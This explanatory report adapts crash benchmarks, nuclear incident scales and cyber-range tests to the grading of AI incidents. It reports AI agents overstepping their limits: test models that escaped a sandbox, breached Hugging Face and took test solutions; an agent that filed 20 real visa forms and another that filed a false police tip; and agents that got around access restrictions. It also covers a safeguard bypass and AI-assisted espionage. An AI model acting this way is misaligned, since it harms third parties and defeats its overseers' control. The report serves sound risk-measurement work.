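| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

For crashes with a serious injury or death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21, a reduction of 95%.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of total traffic in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and raises the number of human drivers' injury crashes to allow for the 32% they don't report to the police. Without that increase, the overall benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

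The benchmark also has to reflect which streets Waymo's cars use. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them Waymo employees, divided each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and calculated:

matched benchmark = Σ(mₛ × λₛ) ÷ Σmₛ

Here mₛ is the number of miles Waymo drove in cell s, and λₛ is the human crash rate there. The result is the crash rate human drivers would have if they spread their driving over the county as Waymo does. Suppose people crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and six times downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. They average 2.8 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi company does 60% of its driving downtown, the matched benchmark is 4.4. A robotaxi crash rate of 3 would be slightly higher than the human average but about a third lower than the matched benchmark.

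The actual adjustments were smaller. Depending on crash severity, matching raised the benchmark by 10–47% in San Francisco and 12–20% in the Phoenix area, while in Los Angeles the change ranged from a 7% fall to a 34% rise. Adjusting for time of day, which was possible only in San Francisco, changed the benchmark by between −2% and +16%. Removing a 47% increase, the largest of these, from Waymo's current San Francisco benchmark would change the reduction in injury crashes from 90% to about 85%. Matching therefore affects the size of Waymo's advantage but not whether it has one, though it could easily reverse the result for a system that was only 20% better or worse than people.

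The human benchmark also changes when Waymo changes where it drives. In March 2026, Waymo gave the overall human rate as 3.91 injury crashes per million miles. Three months later, it gave 3.77. The mix of cities and streets had probably changed, since human drivers were unlikely to have improved that quickly.

### An independent estimate and its critics

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares automated cars with human drivers by another method. Until June 2025, companies had to report even very minor collisions of automated cars to the federal government, while people often don't report theirs to anyone. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless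 cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers.

The figure is based on 64 crashes, and it would have been 36% if the researchers had judged twice as many to be worth reporting. They did not match individual streets, times of day or vehicle types. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. The San Francisco reduction could be smaller partly because some Californian police forces record few or no crashes without injuries, which lowers the human rate. For injury crashes across all the cities, the IIHS reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's estimate. This agreement is reassuring, but both estimates depend on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash reports.

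A common criticism is that Waymo is compared with the average human driver. TechSpot notes that this average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so an attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles attentive, sober people drive, which makes their crash rate very difficult to calculate. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* traces much of the argument over Waymo's record to the different benchmarks that the industry, its critics and its regulators use. A comparison with the average driver can show whether Waymo has reduced harm on the roads, but not whether it drives better than a careful person.

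Newer cars are safer, which could also favour Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study that checked this over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

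Crashes involving driverless cars are less likely to injure someone partly because the cars are often empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of the driverless cars in a sample of more serious crashes had nobody inside. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes, compared with 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. If injuries in Waymo's current crashes rose in the same proportion with every car occupied, its overall reduction in injuries would be roughly 72% instead of 82%. This calculation is crude, since trips with passengers may differ in route, time and speed, but it shows how a system can cause less harm without driving any better.

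Rear-end crashes offer a partial check on all these biases, because a car has much less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the car in front. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Even if the whole 40% came from a faulty benchmark, correcting for it would still leave an 85% reduction in hitting the vehicle in front. Jang used a similar method that doesn't need mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs. Among more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. If driverless cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, both calculations make them look too good.

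Even these rates describe a whole service, including the roads and weather its operator chooses. Waymo's figures exclude freeways and come from cities with little snow, so they don't measure how hazardous the driving software would be in a fixed setting, such as an icy road in Minnesota.

### Why chatbots and agents have no such benchmark

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires crash counts and mileage for both. The law requires companies to report robotaxi crashes, police record many human ones, and governments estimate total miles driven. A mile is also the same unit for both. Even so, only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for this comparison, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

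For chatbots, public estimates of exposure are rough, and comparable figures for humans are mostly missing. It is also unclear who the human counterpart would be, since someone who asks a chatbot about a dose might otherwise have asked a pharmacist, searched the web, phoned a relative or guessed. Each alternative has its own error rate, and nobody records how often relatives give dangerous advice. One chatbot conversation may also replace several short questions to a pharmacist, so a conversation and a question are not equivalent units of use.

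Agents are easier to compare with people when they do a job people already do, such as maintaining a company's software. But companies rarely publish how often their staff delete the wrong files. They also give agents and staff different tasks, and may give the risky ones to whichever they trust more.

A benchmark is most feasible for narrow tasks where someone already checks the result. A hospital could send the same dosing questions to pharmacists and a chatbot, then have reviewers who don't know the source of each answer count dangerous errors per thousand answers. This would measure how often each gives dangerous answers, not how often patients are injured.

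### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Rates describe groups, but an incident report usually has to explain a single event. The usual standard is the AI Incident Database's "but-for" test of whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Nobody can observe whether it would have, because the event happened only once, with the system involved.

Group data can give a starting estimate. Suppose three in a million people who ask a chatbot about doses take an overdose, compared with one in a million similar people who don't ask. Two of every three overdoses among the chatbot's users are then above the normal rate, so the probability that a randomly chosen one would not have happened without the chatbot is at least two-thirds. It could be higher, because the chatbot may also have prevented some overdoses, which would offset some of those it caused in the totals.

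Evidence from the case can change the estimate substantially. The chat log may show that the chatbot recommended ten tablets, but investigators also need to know whether the patient read the answer before taking them. If the patient had already taken the tablets, the chatbot didn't cause the overdose. The case for causation would be much stronger if the patient had written "my doctor said one, are you sure?" Logs can be deleted before anyone asks for them. Anthropic, for example, deletes the traffic it keeps for safety purposes after 30 days in almost all cases.

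Investigators also have to decide what people would have used if the AI had been unavailable. The government issued its order against Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed the model's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other researchers with access to the report could repeat the test.

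If a criminal had used that code, the theft might well have happened without Fable 5, since another model could have written it. But it might not have happened without any AI. Asking whether a harm would have occurred without a particular model helps assess how dangerous that model is compared with its rivals. To assess how much harm AI adds overall, we can ask whether the harm would have occurred without any AI.

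The but-for test can also fail to identify any cause. If a patient asks two chatbots and both recommend the same overdose, removing just one would change nothing, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Investigators can instead ask what would have happened without either chatbot.

An incident that would not have happened without an AI system isn't always evidence that the system is dangerous. If a speeding driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the crash would not have happened if the robotaxi had stayed in its garage. A better way to judge the driving system is to compare it with a careful human driver in the same place, who would probably have been hit too.

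It is usually uncertain whether a harm would have happened without the AI, so an analyst counting harms can record the probability that it would not have, instead of a yes or no. Three injuries with probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30% would then count as 1.8 injuries that would not have happened without the AI.

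## Rating incidents that caused little or no harm

Whether a chatbot's dangerous advice hurts anyone depends partly on luck, so incidents that hurt nobody can also show how dangerous the chatbot is. Nuclear engineers have long had to learn from such incidents because serious reactor accidents are rare. They rate how much protection an incident removed and calculate how likely it was to end in an accident.

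### The International Nuclear Event Scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) in 1990. National authorities give each event a level from 1 to 7, or 0 if it had no significance for safety. They apply three criteria and use the highest result:

- **People and the environment:** the radiation doses people received and the amount of radioactive material released.
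- **Barriers and control:** damage and contamination inside the plant, such as melted fuel.
- **Defence in depth:** the loss of protective layers, such as backup pumps, emergency power and alarms, even if no radiation escaped.

| Level | Name | Loss of protection that qualifies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | None | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | None | Kyshtym, 1957 |
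| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | None | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | None | Tokaimura, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Near-accident with no protective layers left | Vandellòs, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Significant failures of protection | |
| 1 | Anomaly | Minor failures, with considerable protection left | |

At Three Mile Island, much of the reactor core melted but little radiation reached the public, so its level 5 rating reflects damage inside the plant. At Vandellòs, in Spain, a fire disabled several safety systems but released no radiation. It was still rated level 3, the highest level possible for loss of protection alone. That limit is lower if the worst accident that could have followed was small, so a failed alarm on a weak radiation source can't be rated as high as one on a power reactor.

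The main criticism of INES is that its levels track the size of accidents poorly. Each level is supposed to be about ten times as severe as the one below. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) compared the levels with the estimated cost of nuclear accidents and found the two inconsistent. To match its cost, the 2011 Fukushima accident would need to be level 10 or 11, but the scale stops at 7. Cost is an imperfect measure of size too, since it depends on how many people live nearby and how many of them the government evacuates.

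The geophysicist David Smythe objected in 2011 that INES confuses magnitude with intensity, the two things that earthquake scales keep apart. He proposed a magnitude based only on the release:

M = log₁₀(20 × R)

Here R is the radioactivity released into the air outside the plant, in terabecquerels, after converting every substance to an equivalent amount of iodine-131. Common estimates of R are 5.2 million for Chernobyl and 0.9 million for Fukushima, which give magnitudes of 8.0 and 7.3. Both accidents have an INES rating of 7.

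Smythe's formula distinguishes better between large accidents, but it gives the Vandellòs fire no magnitude because the fire released no radioactive material. The defence-in-depth criterion adds information about how dangerous a plant is that the size of a release leaves out, but a level 3 rating doesn't specify how close the event came to an accident.

### Calculating how close an event came

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, has tried to calculate this since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme on the advice of a review group. A precursor is an event that could have led to severe damage to the reactor core if other things had also gone wrong. For each one, NRC staff calculate a conditional core damage probability:

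CCDP = P(core damage, given the event and any equipment that failed with it)

Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the electricity grid (the numbers here are invented). Both emergency generators fail in 1 in 500 such events, and the operators then fail to restore power in time in 1 in 20 cases. The conditional core damage probability (CCDP) is 1/500 × 1/20, or 1 in 10,000. If one generator is away for repair and the other fails 1 time in 50, the CCDP is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. In both events a generator starts and nobody is harmed, but the second was ten times as likely to lead to core damage.

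Sometimes equipment is broken for months and nothing happens to expose the fault. The staff then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that period. If a broken pump raises the annual probability from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 and stays broken for three months, the increase over those three months is 1 in 100,000.

The NRC counts an event or fault as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. NRC staff screened out 141 of the 165 event reports from plant operators in 2024 and fully analysed the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

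One significant precursor was discovered in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the coolant at that spot. Other safety equipment was also in poor condition. The NRC estimated that the probability of core damage had increased by about 6 in 1,000. Because the lining held, the incident would get the lowest grade on a scale of actual harm. Davis-Besse was still the most recent significant precursor when the NRC summarized a decade in which it had documented 138 precursors.

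Unlike severity grades, these probabilities can sensibly be added. Ten events with a CCDP of 1 in 1,000 amount to 0.01 expected accidents. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme mainly aims to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants, rather than the risk from individual plants. An AI version might similarly provide more information about agents in general than about any one model.

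The method depends on a detailed model of the plant, with a failure rate for each pump, valve and generator, and it misses any route to an accident that nobody thought to include. Engineers have decades of records on how often generators fail to start, but the protective layers around AI agents are newer and change every few months.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might be hosting the solutions to the test, then broke into its systems and took the solutions.

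The known harm is modest. Besides obtaining the test solutions, the models used stolen credentials and got into four accounts on other services, two of which they only read. OpenAI did not report any injuries or stolen money. But Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

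Several protections were missing or failed. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and turned off the filters it uses in its products. The test environment's isolation failed, and monitoring didn't stop the attack in time. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity, but Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't connect its test with the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. By then, Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the intrusion.

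The breach is strong evidence of capability, because the models got through the defences of a real company that was not set up as a test target. The evidence about propensity is harder to interpret, because the models were instructed to pursue advanced hacking in the test, though not against Hugging Face, and their usual restraints were reduced. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its product safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the same models would probably do less harm in a product, though their hazard level would be unchanged.

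### Twenty visa applications

In the second case, an Anthropic model had the much easier task of filling in a practice version of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the live US State Department website and submitted 20 real but incomplete applications, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). The model was not one of Anthropic's most advanced.

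According to a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), one application arrived in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. The applications therefore caused almost no harm beyond taking up some staff time.

The model had live internet access, so only the practice page kept it away from the real form. The model also failed to restrain itself, since a careful assistant would have stopped and reported the broken page. Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September, more than four months after the first. If it had noticed the application in May, it might have prevented the 19 in August.

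Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such form submissions with three other kinds of behaviour, including getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. The White House responded that disclosing and correcting such incidents was "not optional", but did not specify a penalty.

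### Grading the two cases

INES doesn't cover AI, so applying its defence-in-depth criterion to these cases takes some judgement. The consequence grades in the table use the five MIT severity levels, and the protection grades go up to 3, the INES limit.

| | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Failed | Absent |
| Filters on dangerous requests | Turned off | Not reported |
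| The model's own restraint | Reduced, then failed | Failed |
| Developer's monitoring | Too late | Too late |
| Defences at the other end | Failed at first, then stopped the intrusion | No application processed |
| **Grade by consequence (1–5)** | 1 or 2, depending on the cost of the clean-up | 1 |
| **Grade by protection lost (0–3)** | 3 | 1 |

The two cases differ in the worst harm that could have followed. A model that can break into a well-known technology company could do serious damage elsewhere, whereas an incomplete visa application would at worst waste more of an official's time. The actual consequences were nearly the same. Counting failed layers wouldn't distinguish the cases either, because none of the developer's own protections stopped the model in either one.

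The grade of 1 for the visa case is debatable, because it rates the particular form rather than the agent's general behaviour. A power reactor's worst possible accident is roughly the same from day to day, but an agent's depends on which website it reaches. In July another Anthropic agent submitted a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, which could have put an innocent person under suspicion. An analyst who rated the general behaviour of completing practice tasks on live sites might well choose 2.

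A precursor calculation would be more informative than either grade, but nobody has the numbers for it. For the Hugging Face breach, it would multiply the chance that the company's security team missed the intrusion by the chance that the models then did serious damage. If the first is between 5% and 50% and the second between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 (both ranges are guesses), the result is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 20. Repeated trials in a copy of the environment could narrow the range. OpenAI could also run them with its usual filters on to test its claim that the filters would have caught the attack.

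### Triggers that don't wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, applied in order, for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The possible outcomes are "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) and "discard".

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the event? |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? |
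| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with other recent incidents? |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised type of harm reached level 4 or 5? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing the event require several countries? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
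| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided event reveal a weakness that others share? |

The immediate triggers require no confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues took the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report a single case of smallpox. They consider such triggers justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that its model helped someone with a weapon, but not what that person did next. Most legal reporting thresholds would not apply until someone was hurt.

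In the researchers' test on ten incidents, five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

One of the two alerts illustrates the near-miss criterion. Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. The database contained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was level 2 or 3, but criminals could have raised it to level 4 or 5. The other alert concerned a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

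An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was rated "discard" because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That rating is defensible, but it means the immediate trigger for weapons depends on evidence that investigators may not have in the first few days.

The results for slowly accumulating harm are less convincing. Users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues report that the incident escalated at the harm criterion, which requires level 4, once they assessed the images together. But they also report that it reached only level 3 in every category under the scale's numerical thresholds. The same is true of their case on psychological harm from chatbots. Two of the five escalations therefore rest on the researchers' judgement that the harm was severe rather than on the scale's thresholds.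 They acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently, and ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the framework would miss a serious one.

The Hugging Face breach would probably escalate immediately, as a loss of developer control. Whether the visa case would too depends on how that phrase is defined. An agent that submits a form its developer didn't want submitted is out of control in a weak sense, but if the definition included such cases, thousands of trivial errors would qualify for an international response. Under a narrower definition, the case would next be judged against the near-miss criterion. Gomez and Machado reserve that criterion for weaknesses that matter to other developers or countries. A habit of working around broken test pages probably does, so the case would lead to an alert.

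### Whether small events predict large ones

People who take near misses as signs of danger sometimes count them to estimate how likely a disaster is. The best-known claim of this kind dates from 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. In 1969, Frank Bird looked at about 1.75 million accident reports and arrived at one serious injury for every 10 minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Safety managers draw these ratios as a triangle and often conclude that reducing the near misses at the base will reduce the serious injuries at the top.

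Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele point out that nobody can find Heinrich's original records. A more important objection is that small and large accidents often have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had treated its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. But a drop in slips and falls is weak evidence that the pressure in a tank is under control. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction tended to move in opposite directions.

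Some evidence suggests that less serious incidents can help predict more serious ones. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites with more of the less serious injuries were also more likely to have a death. Small earthquakes are an excellent guide to how often large ones occur. A region with 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above in a century can expect about 100 of magnitude 5 or above and 10 of magnitude 6 or above, because the same faults produce them all in fairly stable proportions.

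Records of small events also tend to be incomplete, which distorts any ratio of small events to serious ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 63,005 events and conditions that the US programme evaluated between 1969 and 2005. Only 262 had a probability of core damage above 1 in a million, and those 262 don't form a triangle in which less severe events are more common.

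| Probability of core damage | Number of precursors |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 71 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 25 |

Milder precursors should be more common than serious ones, so the programme probably missed many of them. AI incident databases are likely to omit far more of the mild incidents, since most near misses never become public.

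The two AI cases seem to share a cause. In each, a model that could not finish its task the intended way found another way. A fall in the rate of unauthorised form submissions might therefore suggest that more dangerous behaviour is becoming less likely too. But these small incidents are mainly evidence of a model's propensity to work around obstacles, because submitting a form takes no hacking skill. The rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model. Cross reports that Anthropic has cut off live internet access for agents in internal tests while it reviews its security. That should end the false applications even if the next model is more inclined to work around obstacles.

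Gomez and colleagues suggest a more modest use of small harms, based on how banks track their fraud losses and react when the losses leave the normal range. An abnormal rise in minor AI incidents could prompt an investigation without anyone having to predict a disaster from it. They concede that too few AI incidents have been recorded to establish what is normal.

### Heavy-tailed losses

Even a complete record of small events may not reveal how bad the largest will be. Losses have a heavy tail when extreme events are rare but large enough to dominate the total. The usual model is the Pareto distribution:

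P(loss greater than x) = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss in the data and α determines how quickly large losses become rare. One loss in 100 is more than ten times the minimum when α = 2, compared with one in four when α = 0.6. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of real losses keeps jumping upwards as new record losses occur.

Wheatley and colleagues estimated an α of 0.5 to 0.6 for the cost of nuclear accidents after Three Mile Island. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in their data. After 1979, the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail grew heavier. Someone who had followed only the ordinary accidents would have concluded that nuclear power was becoming safer in every respect.

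No one knows whether losses from AI incidents have such a tail, and a small sample can't settle it. Suppose an analyst has 20 incidents with losses above $1 million and estimates α at 0.8. The standard error is roughly α ÷ √20, or 0.18, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.15. The best estimate is that one such incident in 250 will cost more than $1 billion, but the figure is one in 22 at the low end of the interval and one in 2,800 at the high end.

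This calculation also assumes that the largest losses follow the same curve as the small ones. Wheatley and colleagues found that the worst nuclear accidents were larger than the curve for the rest would predict, which they attribute to accidents running out of control once they pass a certain point. An AI incident could run out of control in the same way if, for example, an agent copied itself to other machines faster than people could shut it down. Engineers could not find that point by observing more visa applications. They would have to study directly how an incident could reach it, as the NRC does when it works out what else would have had to fail at Davis-Besse.

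## Calibrating damage against test targets: the case of cyberattacks

A fragility curve for AI would give the probability that a system of a given ability harms a particular kind of target. Researchers would have to measure it on targets whose resistance is known, and the resistance of victims in real incidents seldom is. For hacking, researchers can build the targets themselves. A cyber range is a simulated company network that an AI model tries to take over. Its builders know what defences it has, and they can restore it after each attack and repeat the test.

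### One weak network and one hardened one

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published results for several ranges. One, "The Last Ones", is a weakly defended network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first full takeover by an AI model, in April 2026.

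The institute then spent five months on a hardened network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run.

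The table combines the two sets of results. A dash means no result for that pair.

| Model | Weak network | Hardened network | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 5 | – | about $85 per run |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – | about $85 per run |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – | not given |
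| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | failed every attempt | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 11 of 11 | median 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 12 of 12 | median 15.4 hours, $168 |

The times and costs for the Astra models come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

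Both networks were easier to attack than a real company's in some ways. Nobody was watching for the attack or responding to it. On the weak network, the models started with access already gained and were not penalized for setting off an alarm. On Zero Energy, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so although they had no login details, they started in much the same position as an attacker with a foothold. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is right for measuring capability but makes the results a poor guide to what the public versions would do.

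Other differences from a real company are harder to weigh. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so there are fewer ways in but also less network to get through. Unlike the weak network, Zero Energy had no route planted for the models to find.

With so few runs, some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the later version of Mythos Preview may be no better than the first. The Astra results are firmer, because a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in 12 runs in a row only about 3% of the time.

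But a perfect score also means the test has saturated, as the tornado scale does once a house is destroyed. Zero Energy can't measure how far the Astra models' abilities exceed what it requires, and the institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". The two models still differ in time and cost, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of the other's time and about 40% of the money. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures aren't conclusive, because the institute says it might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompting.

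The table is not yet a fragility curve. No row has results for both networks, and the institute calls Zero Energy significantly harder but can't say by how much. The curve also needs a measure of the models' ability that doesn't depend on these two networks, just as an instrument measures shaking without reference to the buildings. Short hacking tasks might provide one. The institute has 96 of them at four levels of difficulty, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of those at the expert level. If enough models took both kinds of test, an analyst could plot the chance of taking over each network against the short-task score.

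### From a breach back to ability

Even this rough table shows why the target matters. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, so an AI system that breached an equally strong network without human help would probably be more capable than Sol. A breach of a weak network would be consistent with the capability of Mythos Preview, the Astra models or anything between them.

Bayes' rule can quantify this inference. Suppose an analyst sorts AI systems into three levels: low (like Claude Opus 4.6), middle (like Mythos Preview in April) and high (like GPT-6.2 Astra). A single attempt on the weak network has a 5%, 30% or 95% chance of success, depending on the level. On the hardened network, the chances are 0.5%, 5% and 95%. The 30% is a measured rate and the 95% for the hardened network is close to a measured rate, but the other four figures are guesses. The starting probabilities for the three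 levels are also invented.

| Evidence | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Weak network breached on the only attempt | 14% | 42% | 44% |
| Weak network breached at least once in ten attempts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Hardened network breached on the only attempt | 3% | 13% | 84% |
| Hardened network breached at least once in ten attempts | 12% | 48% | 40% |

If a system breaches the hardened network on its only attempt, there is a 3% chance that it is in the low group, so the breach sets a probable minimum for the attacker's ability. If it breaches a weak network after ten attempts, the chance that it is in the low group is 38%, and the high level is hardly more likely than it was at the start.

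The number of attempts matters about as much as the strength of the target, but incident records rarely include it. Attempts can be very cheap. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length run on the weak network costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. That model got less far than Opus 4.5, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

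### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat reported four. Logan Graham of Anthropic said in sworn testimony that most of the attempts failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

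Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. People chose the targets and decided whether to go ahead with an attack, whether to use stolen credentials and what to take.

Four successes against 30 targets is a rate of 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 31%. The larger problem is that outsiders don't know how the targets' defences varied. All 30 may have been equally well defended, each with a 13% chance of being breached, or four may have been poorly defended and the other 26 too well defended for the attackers to breach.

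The list of industries doesn't show how hard the targets were to breach, because a technology company with excellent security may still have one neglected server. Anthropic's report does not describe how well any target was defended, how many attempts each one faced or which version of Claude the group used. Anthropic also banned accounts as it identified them over ten days, so some attacks may have failed because they were interrupted rather than through lack of ability.

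The human share is also hard to interpret. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that the hardest part was building the software framework that directed Claude, and that people did it. The 10–20% figure seems to describe the operation once that framework was running. People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Klein and Graham both compared the output to that of a team of about ten people. This measures the labour saved, which lets a group attack more organisations, though not necessarily better-defended ones.

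The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could check, and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and had existing detections. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated and which could have been done with standard tools. Easterly's objection matters more for judging Claude's hazard level, because if the same hackers would have breached the same four organisations with standard tools, the intrusions provide evidence about the hackers and the victims but very little about Claude.

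Judging from the intrusions alone, Claude's unaided ability could fall anywhere in the calibration table. It would be at the bottom if the four victims had weak defences and skilled people supplied what Claude lacked. It would be at the top if the targets were at least as hard as Zero Energy, with security staff on duty, and the people did little more than approve each stage. No network in the table has active defenders, so nobody knows whether even the Astra models would do better than 13% against such targets.

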